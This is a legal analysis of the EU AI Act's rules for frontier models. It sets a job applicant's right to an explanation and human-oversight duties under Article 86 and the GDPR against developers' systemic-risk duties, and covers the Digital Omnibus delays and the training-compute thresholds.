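# Individual rights and systemic-risk duties in the EU AI Act's rules for frontier models

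## Two sets of rules for the same frontier model

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages until August 2028. Most of the rules depend on what people use AI for. A few uses are illegal, some must meet strict requirements, and most face few rules or none. One chapter instead places duties on the companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, regardless of how customers use them.

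A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, can come under two sets of rules at once. When an employer or a bank uses an AI product built on the model to help decide who gets a job or a loan, the people affected will have a right to an explanation, and the employer or bank will have to keep competent people in charge of the product, a duty known as human oversight. The company that developed the model must also assess and reduce its large-scale risks, which the Act calls systemic risks. The explanation right and human oversight protect individual applicants and borrowers, while the developer's duties concern harms that could reach very many people, including people who have never used the model.

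### One model, two products

Suppose a developer trains a frontier model and sells access to it through a chatbot under its own name. A recruitment-software firm pays to use the same model and builds it into a tool that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. An employer buys the tool and uses it to choose whom to interview.

The Act distinguishes the model from the products built on it. *Article 3*, in the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, that can influence the world around it. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and go into many different products. Under *Recital 97*, part of the Act's preamble reproduced on the same site, a model becomes a system only when someone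 adds further parts, such as a user interface. The example therefore contains one model and two systems, the chatbot and the hiring tool.

The provider of a model or system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. The developer in the example is the provider of both the model and the chatbot. The software firm is the provider of the hiring tool, even if it did not train any model itself. The employer is a deployer, an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. A jobseeker who uses the chatbot at home to tidy up a CV is neither a provider nor a deployer.

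The hiring tool is high-risk because of its use. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example, along with exam scoring and credit scoring that can prevent someone from getting a loan. The Commission reasons that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a given result, so it is hard to tell whether an applicant was treated unfairly. (A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, as in robot-assisted surgery.) The chatbot, sold as a general assistant, is not on the list. Its main obligations as a product concern transparency, such as letting users know that they are dealing with a machine.

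Under Recital 97, the developer's duties for a model continue to apply when the model is built into a system, in addition to any rules for the system itself. A company is exempt if it uses its own model purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk are "always" subject to the relevant obligations.

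The Act defines systemic risk more narrowly than ordinary speech does. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that use the model. An unfair ranking of one applicant does not meet this definition, but a flaw that made thousands of products discriminate might, since the definition includes fundamental rights. Such a flaw is one case where the two sets of rules could overlap.

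Different authorities also supervise different parts of the example. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes enforcement as shared between the member states and the Commission. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, through its AI Office. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to give the AI Office sole charge of most systems whose provider developed the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. The AI Office would therefore supervise both the model and the chatbot, while a national authority would supervise the software firm's hiring tool. If the developer sold its own hiring tool, the AI Office would generally supervise that too, but an outside employer using it would still answer to the national authority.

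### How the model chapter and the explanation right entered the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained neither the chapter on models nor the right to an explanation. It sorted AI by the risk of its use into unacceptable, high and limited risk, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). This approach resembles product safety law. It suits a tool with a known purpose, such as scoring exams, but is awkward for a model that can both draft contracts and debug software, because such a model has no single use to classify.

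OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that its popularity took EU legislators by surprise. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its negotiating position a week after the launch and left most of the detail on general-purpose AI for later. The European Parliament went further in June 2023, proposing direct duties for developers of what it called foundation models.

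That proposal nearly made the talks fail. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models themselves and argued for codes of conduct instead, partly out of concern for young European developers such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. In December the negotiators agreed that every provider of a general-purpose model would have basic duties, mostly about documentation, and that providers of models with systemic risk would have heavier ones. The final law kept codes as a way for developers to show that they meet these binding duties.

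The right to an explanation has a longer history. Cotogni's *The Explainability of Automated Decision-Making* traces EU rules on automated decisions over some thirty years, from the Data Protection Directive through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Lawyers have long disputed whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. The 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not settle the dispute. It set requirements, including human oversight, for those who make and use AI systems, but AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) points out that it offered no rights or remedies to the people affected by those systems.

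Parliament added a right to an explanation in its 2023 amendments. The right was *Article 68c* in the compromise that member states' representatives endorsed on 2 February 2024, and it became Article 86 after renumbering. The official wording, on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, lets a person obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. In the example, the applicant would ask the employer, which probably knows least about how the model works.

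### What applies when

The two sets of rules now follow different timetables. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the Digital Omnibus.

| Date | What starts to apply | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI, such as social scoring | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models | Unchanged |
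| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the model duties; transparency rules | Unchanged |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material | New in 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, such as hiring, credit and education | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 |

In December 2026, the AI Office can already enforce the frontier model developer's duties, but the high-risk rules will not bind the software firm and the employer for another year. The right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, so in effect it will not apply until then either.

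For some products the wait may be much longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit is sold before the relevant date, the same exemption covers later units of the same type and model. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.) A CV-ranking tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for as long as its design did not change significantly. How much this matters depends on what counts as a significant change. Replacing the underlying frontier model with its successor looks like one, though the provision does not settle this. Firms that build on frontier models will want to make that replacement fairly often.

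### Why the high-risk rules slipped

The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, according to the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council took its decision on 29 June. The presidents of both institutions signed the Regulation on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply. (The Parliament's research service dates the adoption to 29 May, which does not match the record in the Official Journal.)

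The European Union says it postponed the rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment procedures the rules need. It says keeping the original date would have raised costs unjustifiably. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) press release, the aim was to prevent legal uncertainty.

The standards were late. They turn the Act's general requirements into technical specifications, and a company that follows them is legally presumed to comply. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then an extended one of August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

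Late standards only partly explain the delay. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, points out that standards are voluntary and companies can show compliance in other ways, so the rules could legally have applied without them. She considers the member states' delays more important, because the rules could not have worked without national authorities to enforce them. This seems right as a matter of law, though compliance would still have been more expensive and less certain for a small software firm with no standard to follow.

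Industry had been pressing for relief well before the proposal. Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026), a law firm's briefing, mentions repeated concerns from industry and others about late standards and the cost of compliance. Those complaints overlap with the official reasons. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank and author of an influential report on European competitiveness, had a more basic objection. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* reports that he called for a suspension of the high-risk rules, and Verfassungsblog (2026) quotes him as wanting a pause "until we better understand the drawbacks". Such doubts about the rules themselves could remain after the standards arrive, when a delay justified only by late standards should end.

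Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, the conservative ECR group, the liberal Renew Europe group and two groups further to the right thought the simplification did not go far enough. The Greens and The Left saw no need to reopen the Act and said the EU had "yielded to blackmail". Opinion was similarly split outside Parliament. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry found the wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far.

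The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo makes a different objection in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). She argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that new dates cannot fix the faults in its design. The standards are meant to cover sectors as different as healthcare, policing and education, so one that works in a hospital may be almost meaningless in a school. Few certification bodies can assess a product under several EU laws at once. She also doubts that fundamental rights benefit from rules so complex that only companies with plenty of lawyers, money and time can navigate them.

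Raposo's point about standards is hard to dismiss, because if most of them are still missing in late 2027, the case for another postponement will be much the same as in 2025. The charge of overregulation has less support, since she gives no estimate of what compliance costs or of which products it has kept off the market. Besides moving dates, the Omnibus eased some rules. For instance, it softened the duty to make staff competent in AI and extended simplified quality-management rules from the very smallest firms to all small and medium-sized ones. But it left the core requirements for a hiring tool in place, so anyone who thought them excessive in 2025 still has reason to think so.

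### What "superhuman" means

By the time the high-risk rules apply, the models inside high-risk systems will probably be much more capable than those the legislators had in mind. People often call such models superhuman. A system is superhuman at a task if it outperforms the best human experts at it. Chess programs have been superhuman at chess for decades but cannot do anything else. Frontier models are far broader, but they can still surpass every expert at one task and make elementary mistakes at another.

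The same can be true within a single product. A hiring tool might predict which applicants will still be in the job after two years better than any recruiter, but be worse than most recruiters at recognizing why a career break should not count against someone. Labeling the whole tool superhuman, or not superhuman, would hide the difference that matters to the applicant.

The Act defines neither "superhuman" nor "frontier". Its nearest term is "high-impact capabilities", which is defined by comparison with the most advanced models, not with people. A model could therefore meet the definition without outperforming experts at anything. Difficulties also begin below the superhuman level. The person checking the hiring tool's rankings is unlikely to be the best recruiter in the world, so a tool can outperform that person long before it outperforms every expert.

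Both sets of rules depend on human abilities. An explanation helps a rejected applicant only if it reflects what the tool did and the applicant can understand it. Oversight requires someone at the employer who can notice a bad ranking and has grounds to overrule it. The developer's duties require people, at the company or at the AI Office, who can find out what the model is able to do and whether the precautions work. More capable models could make all of this harder, though perhaps not to the same degree or at the same time, which raises the question of which set of rules would still work.

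## What a person affected by an AI decision can demand

Suppose a logistics company advertises a job for a warehouse planner and receives 400 applications. Its hiring tool, which a software firm built on a frontier model, scores every CV out of 100. A recruiter looks at the 40 highest-scoring candidates, invites eight to interview and rejects everyone else. One rejected applicant has done similar work for ten years. She suspects the tool marked her down for the two years she spent caring for a parent.

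Article 86 of the AI Act gives people in her position the right to ask the company for an explanation. It is doubtful whether the right has any effect before December 2027, but it is easier to understand if we first assume that the high-risk rules apply in full.

### Who has the right

Article 86 of the AI Act covers a decision that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system. If a company rejects an applicant on that basis, the company is the deployer and the rejection is its decision. It is less clear how much the output must have contributed. Recital 171, in the Act's preamble, refers to decisions based mainly on the output, which is a stricter test than the article's.

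Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, favor a broad reading in which the right covers any use of a system that could, by its nature, materially influence the result. They reason that the legislators would hardly have created a right that added nothing to existing privacy law. Wendehorst has a stake in this, since her earlier study for the ministry proposed individual rights of this kind. The applicant qualifies on either reading, because her score alone kept her CV from reaching the recruiter. The choice of reading would matter more for someone the recruiter interviewed and then rejected, since the company could argue that the interview decided the outcome.

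The system must also be on the Annex III list. The list includes tools for recruiting or selecting people, and Wendehorst and Dorffner give filtering applications and evaluating candidates as examples. It also includes uses in education, credit, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. Article 86 excludes one category on the list, the safety components of critical infrastructure such as power grids. It also excludes AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product. A patient whose doctor relied on an AI medical device would therefore usually have no claim under Article 86.

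Some tools on the list are not high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A program that puts every CV into the same format might qualify. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work. Scoring CVs is hard to describe as anything but profiling. Wendehorst and Dorffner add that an employer who buys a high-risk tool cannot avoid explaining its decisions by claiming to have used the tool only for minor tasks. Otherwise, any employer could deny people an explanation by making that claim.

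The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. Most commentators take "legal effects" to mean creating, removing or changing someone's legal position. The applicant had no contract to lose, so she would probably rely on a similarly significant effect, which should not be difficult to show. The preamble to the GDPR uses nearly the same phrase and gives online recruitment without human involvement as an example. Wendehorst and Dorffner also include a failure to invite someone to interview among the decisions that Article 86 could cover.

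Finally, the person must consider the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the test depends on her own view, she does not have to prove discrimination before asking for an explanation. This makes sense, since she needs the explanation to find out whether there was any. Her suspicion about the career break clearly concerns a fundamental right, because women take more such breaks than men and penalizing the breaks could amount to indirect sex discrimination. A court might be less receptive to an applicant who was only annoyed, although the wording gives the employer little room to dispute her view of the decision.

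### What the company has to tell her

The applicant can ask for an explanation of the role the system played in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Under Recital 171, the explanation should also give her a basis for exercising her rights. A reply that "our recruiters use AI to support their work" would not meet that standard, because it contains nothing she could challenge.

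In a useful reply, the company might explain that the tool scored all 400 applications, that the recruiter read only those above 71, and that hers scored 52. It would also say that she lost points mainly for having no recent experience with the company's planning software and for being out of work for two years. She could take this information to a lawyer or an equality body. However, Article 86 does not entitle her to have her application reconsidered, and it sets no deadline for the company's answer.

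Lawyers disagree about what such an explanation should contain. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), a study of credit scoring, finds the usual technical methods for generating explanations inadequate and argues for defining "explanation" broadly enough to include the justification for a decision. In the hiring example, a list of the factors that lowered the applicant's score would show her how she lost points, but a justification would have to connect those factors to the job, for instance by giving a reason why two years away from work makes someone a worse warehouse planner.

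The phrase "main elements of the decision" can be read to mean the employer's reasons for rejecting an applicant, since the decision consists of more than the AI tool's score. This reading would also suit the employer, who can justify a rejection without knowing how a frontier model works. But the employer could afterwards write a respectable justification that has little to do with why the tool ranked the applicant low. An applicant would do best to insist on both the employer's reasons and an explanation of the tool's ranking.

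The employer will need help with the technical part. Article 13 requires the software firm to supply instructions that let the employer interpret the tool's output. Under Article 25(4), the firm and its component suppliers must also agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs. The European Union's 2026 amendments made breaches of that duty subject to fines. The right therefore depends on information passing from the component suppliers to the software firm and then to the employer, but the applicant has no Article 86 claim against the suppliers or the firm.

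There are two exceptions. Paragraph 2 lets other EU law, or national law that complies with EU law, exclude or restrict the right. A law protecting police investigation methods might do this. Under paragraph 3, Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, for example, entitles loan applicants to an explanation when a lender's credit assessment involves automated processing. A rejected borrower would use that right first and turn to Article 86 only for whatever the directive did not cover. For the job applicant, the obvious place to look for an overlapping right is the GDPR.

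### When a chatbot counts as a hiring tool

A recruiter at a smaller firm without a specialist tool might paste 40 CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and ask for the best five. The applicants' right to an explanation then depends on whether the chatbot has become a high-risk system.

Annex III covers systems *intended* for recruitment, and it is normally the provider's intention that counts. Under the definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, the provider's instructions, technical documentation, and sales and promotional material determine the intended purpose. A developer that sells its chatbot as a general assistant is therefore not selling a high-risk system. That could change if its advertisements showed personnel departments using the chatbot to shortlist candidates.

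Responsibility can also move to the employer. Article 25 treats a deployer as the provider of a system if it changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, and this expressly includes general-purpose systems. The small firm would then have the same duties that the software firm has for its hiring tool, including risk management, technical documentation and an assessment of whether the system complies. It could hardly perform them for a chatbot that another company built. The chatbot's developer would normally have to cooperate and share information, but it can avoid this by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system.

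It is unclear whether a recruiter changes a chatbot's purpose simply by typing a request. One could argue that this requires something more lasting, such as a company policy or a specially configured assistant. But then a firm could avoid explaining its rejections by choosing a tool that nobody designed or tested for hiring, which would be perverse. If a typed request is enough, however, a small business would become the provider of a high-risk system after a few minutes of careless chatbot use. The applicant's interest seems to favor treating a request as enough, at least where a firm regularly screens candidates this way.

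The Commission is supposed to clear up such questions in guidelines on high-risk classification, which Article 6(5) required it to publish, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. The Omnibus excluded that paragraph from the general delay. In August, Kowalski (2026), a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft, could still only refer companies to a draft when advising them on their preparations.

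### Duties that apply before anyone asks

An applicant who does not know that a machine scored her CV is unlikely to ask what part it played. Article 26(11) therefore requires deployers to tell people when they use an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Wendehorst and Dorffner observe that this duty reaches further than Article 86, since the decision need not have a significant effect or follow from the system's output. They also note that if the employer stays silent, an applicant may suspect that it used AI but have no evidence. They propose that courts share the burden by requiring the employer to give some account of how it reached its decision when there are objective signs of AI use, including the fact that such tools are common in the sector. The Act itself contains no such rule.

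Other duties concern the people in charge of the tool. Article 14, which has its own page on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14* site, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As *EU AI Act human oversight* notes, the 2021 proposal was thinner on this point than the final law, which lists five abilities. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

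- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behavior;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Under Article 26, the employer has a matching duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior recruiter who isn't allowed to override the ranking would lack the authority, and one who has never learned what the scores measure would lack the training.

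The company in the example might satisfy all of this and still do nothing for the applicant. Its recruiter may understand the tool well and have full power to reverse a low score, but she sees only the top 40 candidates, so she has no occasion to reverse anyone else's. Articles 14 and 26 do not plainly require her to open the other 360 files. An employer that took oversight seriously would at least sample them, which would also show whether career breaks were dragging scores down. (How well overseers perform when they do look is a separate matter.)

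Article 26 also helps the applicant by requiring the employer to keep any automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months. Article 86 sets no time limit for a request, but an applicant who waited a year might find that the record of her score no longer existed. Article 26 also requires employers to inform workers' representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, which gives unions and works councils a chance to raise concerns that one rejected applicant could not substantiate alone.

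Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm it could cause, how human oversight will work and what they will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. They send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules on AI systems.

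The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A city council that bought the hiring tool would have to carry out the assessment, but the logistics company would not, even though its tool makes the same mistakes. Article 27 also does not entitle the applicant to a copy of any assessment.

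### The older route through the GDPR

The GDPR has given people rights over automated decisions since 2018. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Article 22 includes a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. This right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give her view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

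| | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated ones, in any field | Ones based on an Annex III system's output, even if a person took part |
| What the company must explain | The logic involved and the likely consequences | The system's role and the decision's main elements |
| Right to contest or to human review | Yes, for decisions based on contract or consent | No |
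| Time to answer | One month, with possible extensions | None set |
| Where to complain | Data protection authority, which must handle the complaint | Market surveillance authority, which need not act |
| In effect | Since May 2018 | In practice, December 2027 at the earliest |

The word "solely" has long been the main obstacle. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who denies a loan on an AI system's recommendation. Article 22 does not apply unless the employee merely rubber-stamps the recommendation. Wendehorst and Dorffner add that many lawyers thought any genuine individual review took a decision outside the article, even if the reviewer relied too heavily on the machine.

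The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA calculated a score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise a borrower could have been left without an explanation, because the lender would have been unable to explain the score and the agency would have had no duty to do so.

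The GDPR may therefore already be enough for the job applicant. Nobody at the company read her CV, and her score alone ruled her out, so her rejection looks solely automated even without the SCHUFA ruling. If the recruiter had read all 400 applications with the scores beside them, the applicant would have to argue that the company drew strongly on the scores. The Court has not decided whether its reasoning in SCHUFA extends to a score an employer produces for its own use, though the risk to the applicant is much the same.

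Wendehorst and Dorffner think that the SCHUFA ruling removed much of the need for a separate right in the AI Act. Article 86 still matters mainly when a person really did consider the application but the tool influenced the result. An applicant's claim under the GDPR therefore becomes weaker, and her need for Article 86 greater, as the employer takes human oversight more seriously.

### What counts as an adequate explanation

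The fullest guidance on what an explanation must contain comes from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check suggested that she could not afford it. She asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had carried out the check, how it had reached that conclusion. The firm withheld the details, citing trade secrecy.

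The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data to reach the result. A complex mathematical formula or a detailed account of every step in the calculation would not be enough, because most people could not use either. The Court suggested that a company might instead show how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

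The Court held that when a company claims the disputed information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The company cannot refuse simply by invoking secrecy, and national law cannot rule out access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

This means the company using the hiring tool could not satisfy the applicant by sending her the model's parameters, even if it had them. It could tell her that the same CV without the two-year gap would have scored 74, just above the cut-off, which would be more useful to her than technical documentation.

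*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the limits of such explanations with a loan. A bank refuses a 32-year-old who has $4,000 in her account and tells her that $14,000 would have been enough. She will naturally assume that $15,000 would work too and that the advice will still hold in two years, once she has saved the money. With a complex model, neither assumption is safe, because a balance above $14,000 or a slightly higher age could lead to another refusal, and she could not tell this from the explanation.

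Günther and colleagues propose adding a card that shows when the advice holds. On one of their sample cards, for a simple model trained on German credit data, the advice to an applicant is to build up savings of 100 Deutschmarks. This advice remains valid for any higher amount as long as she does not open a checking account, but a new job might change the outcome. They suggest that providers could supply such cards and deployers could use them to prepare explanations under Article 86.

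This problem is most serious for someone who wants to apply again. The job applicant wants to know whether the company treated her unfairly, so it matters less whether the advice would still hold when she is two years older. But she needs to know whether the career break alone led to her rejection, or whether the tool would also have rejected her for something unrelated.

The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling interprets the GDPR and does not bind anyone under Article 86. But both provisions aim to give people enough information to challenge a decision, so the Court would probably not accept a raw formula under Article 86 after rejecting one under the GDPR. Article 86 could require more in one respect, because the employer has to explain its own part in the decision as well as the AI system's.

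In November 2025, in a separate proposal on data law, the Commission suggested rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are lawful. A company could then treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would make fully automated screening easier to defend but would not remove the right to information in Article 15(1)(h). In October 2026, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* still presented the original Article 22 as the law.

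### If the company refuses

If the company ignores the applicant's request under Article 86, she can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, but Wendehorst and Dorffner consider the word "complaint" misleading. Anyone can submit one, whether or not the breach affected them, and the authority has no duty to act on it. Parliament's 2023 version would have required the authority to keep complainants informed and given them a judicial remedy if it did nothing, but neither guarantee survived the negotiations. Article 85 now serves mainly to supply the authority with information, which makes it closer to a tip-off than to the GDPR's complaint procedure.

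She could also sue. The Act leaves the procedure to national law, and Wendehorst and Dorffner examine the options in Austria. They think she could ask a civil court to order a private company to provide the explanation. Damages would be harder to obtain, because her loss would mainly be a poorer chance of challenging the rejection. They recommend that Austria allow compensation for non-material harm, because they doubt that damages would be an effective remedy without it.

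Cheaper routes may be closed to the people who need them. In Austria, for example, consumer conciliation bodies propose settlements that neither side has to accept. They can handle disputes over Article 86 between a bank and its customers, but only if there is a contract, and a person whom the bank turned down does not have one. If a public authority made the decision, the deadline for appealing it would usually pass before a separate case produced the explanation.

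The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for failing to tell people about the use of a high-risk system, but these fines do not apply to breaches of Article 86. Wendehorst and Dorffner conclude that member states must still provide an effective penalty for such breaches, which could be a fine or something milder.

The Omnibus then created an exception for systems supervised by the AI Office, which can impose the higher fines for breaches of any applicable provision, including those outside the original list. A frontier developer that rejected job applicants with its own hiring tool and refused to explain why could therefore be fined up to 3% of turnover. For the same conduct, the logistics company would face only whatever penalty its national law provides.

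### A right that applies to nothing yet

National courts have already asked the Court of Justice about Article 86. In *Yettel Bulgaria*, a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and he argued that its automatic fee calculation fell under the article. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), a law firm's briefing, the Sofia District Court referred 17 questions in November 2024. The questions include whether a company must explain which algorithm and inputs produced an invoice, whether a judge can order it to hand over source code, and whether the customer can demand human review.

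The answers would be valuable, but this case may not provide them. Calculating a phone bill is not obviously an Annex III use, and Article 86 did not yet apply when the dispute arose. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) reported in late May that this case and a second one on Article 86, C-245/25, were still pending. He thought that neither could succeed under Article 86 yet and that both had problems beyond timing.

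Before the Omnibus, lawyers expected the timing problem to end on 2 August 2026, when Article 86 was due to start applying according to Stanciu's *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung* (2025). SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) explains that the Omnibus kept the Act's general start date and postponed only particular obligations and categories of system. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

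Section 1 contains Article 6, which makes the systems in Annex III high-risk. Until December 2027, there is a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems, but the rule that makes a hiring tool high-risk does not apply. The duty to notify applicants is in Section 3, so it does not apply until then either. The wording most naturally implies that nobody can use Article 86 before December 2027, but the Court could read it differently.

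An applicant could try to argue the opposite. Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and the hiring tool is on that list. The legislators postponed three sections by name and left Article 86 unchanged, which might have been deliberate. Their stated reasons for the delay, missing standards and unprepared authorities, also have little bearing on Article 86, since an employer doesn't need a technical standard to tell an applicant that a recruiter never opened her CV.

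Article 111(2) exempts older systems whose design has not changed significantly, which makes that argument much harder to win. The exemption frees operators from everything in the Regulation except its prohibitions, and Osborne Clarke's text defines "operator" to include deployers. Every hiring tool in use today would therefore be exempt even if Article 6 applied. The applicant's best reply is that the Regulation's preamble explains the exemption mostly as a way to spare providers new requirements and certification, and explaining a decision to a rejected candidate involves neither. But the article is broader than the preamble, which cannot override it.

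The exemption will also continue after the delay ends. Two companies could reject applicants on the same day in 2029, one using a tool that came onto the market in November 2027 and has not changed significantly, and the other using a tool launched three months later. Only the second company's applicant would have a right under Article 86. The first company's applicant might never learn that an AI system had scored her, because the exemption also covers the duty to notify her.

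Recital 177 equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as an unplanned change that affects a system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. But the definition compares the change with what the provider foresaw in its original conformity assessment, which a tool from 2026 will never have had. If authorities treat each new frontier model inside a hiring tool as a significant change, most exemptions will be short. Otherwise, many applicants will have to rely for years on the GDPR, which will help them only where the decision was in substance automated.

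## What developers of the most capable models must do

The developer of a frontier model has duties that concern the public at large and apply whether or not anyone makes a request. If the model is used in a hiring tool, the developer does not owe a rejected applicant an explanation. The Commission can already fine developers that breach their duties on new models, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

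Suppose the developer plans a successor to that model. The new model will have 400 billion parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. The developer will train it on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and then sell access to it in the EU. The heaviest duties apply only if the Act classifies the model as having systemic risk.

### How the Act classifies a model

Systemic risk under Article 3(65) requires "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities at or above the level of the most advanced models. A developer can hardly tell whether a model will meet this standard before it exists, and the standard rises whenever a competitor releases something better. The Act therefore adds a proxy that the developer can calculate in advance. Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point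 operations (basic arithmetic steps).

A common rule of thumb gives a rough estimate of this figure:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is there because, for each token, a computer performs about two operations per parameter to produce the model's prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For the planned model:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

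This is 3.6 times the threshold, so the presumption applies. A model with about 111 billion parameters would already reach the threshold if trained on the same data.

The estimate can be far off if the developer applies it carelessly. In many recent models, only some of the parameters process each token. If only a tenth did, the total would be 3.6 × 10^24 and the model would fall below the threshold. Later stages, such as training the model to follow instructions, raise the total. Article 51 counts the "cumulative" computation used for training, so a developer close to the threshold could not safely ignore them.

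A second, lower threshold helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the Act, but are not legally binding. According to the Commission's questions and answers on the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. Under Articles 53 and 54, developers of all such models must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to the firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties unless their model has systemic risk.

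Of these duties, giving information to other firms comes closest to helping the job applicant. The information covers the model's intended tasks, its technical specifications and where its training data came from. The software firm can learn from it what the model is suited to, but not why the model gave one CV 52 points.

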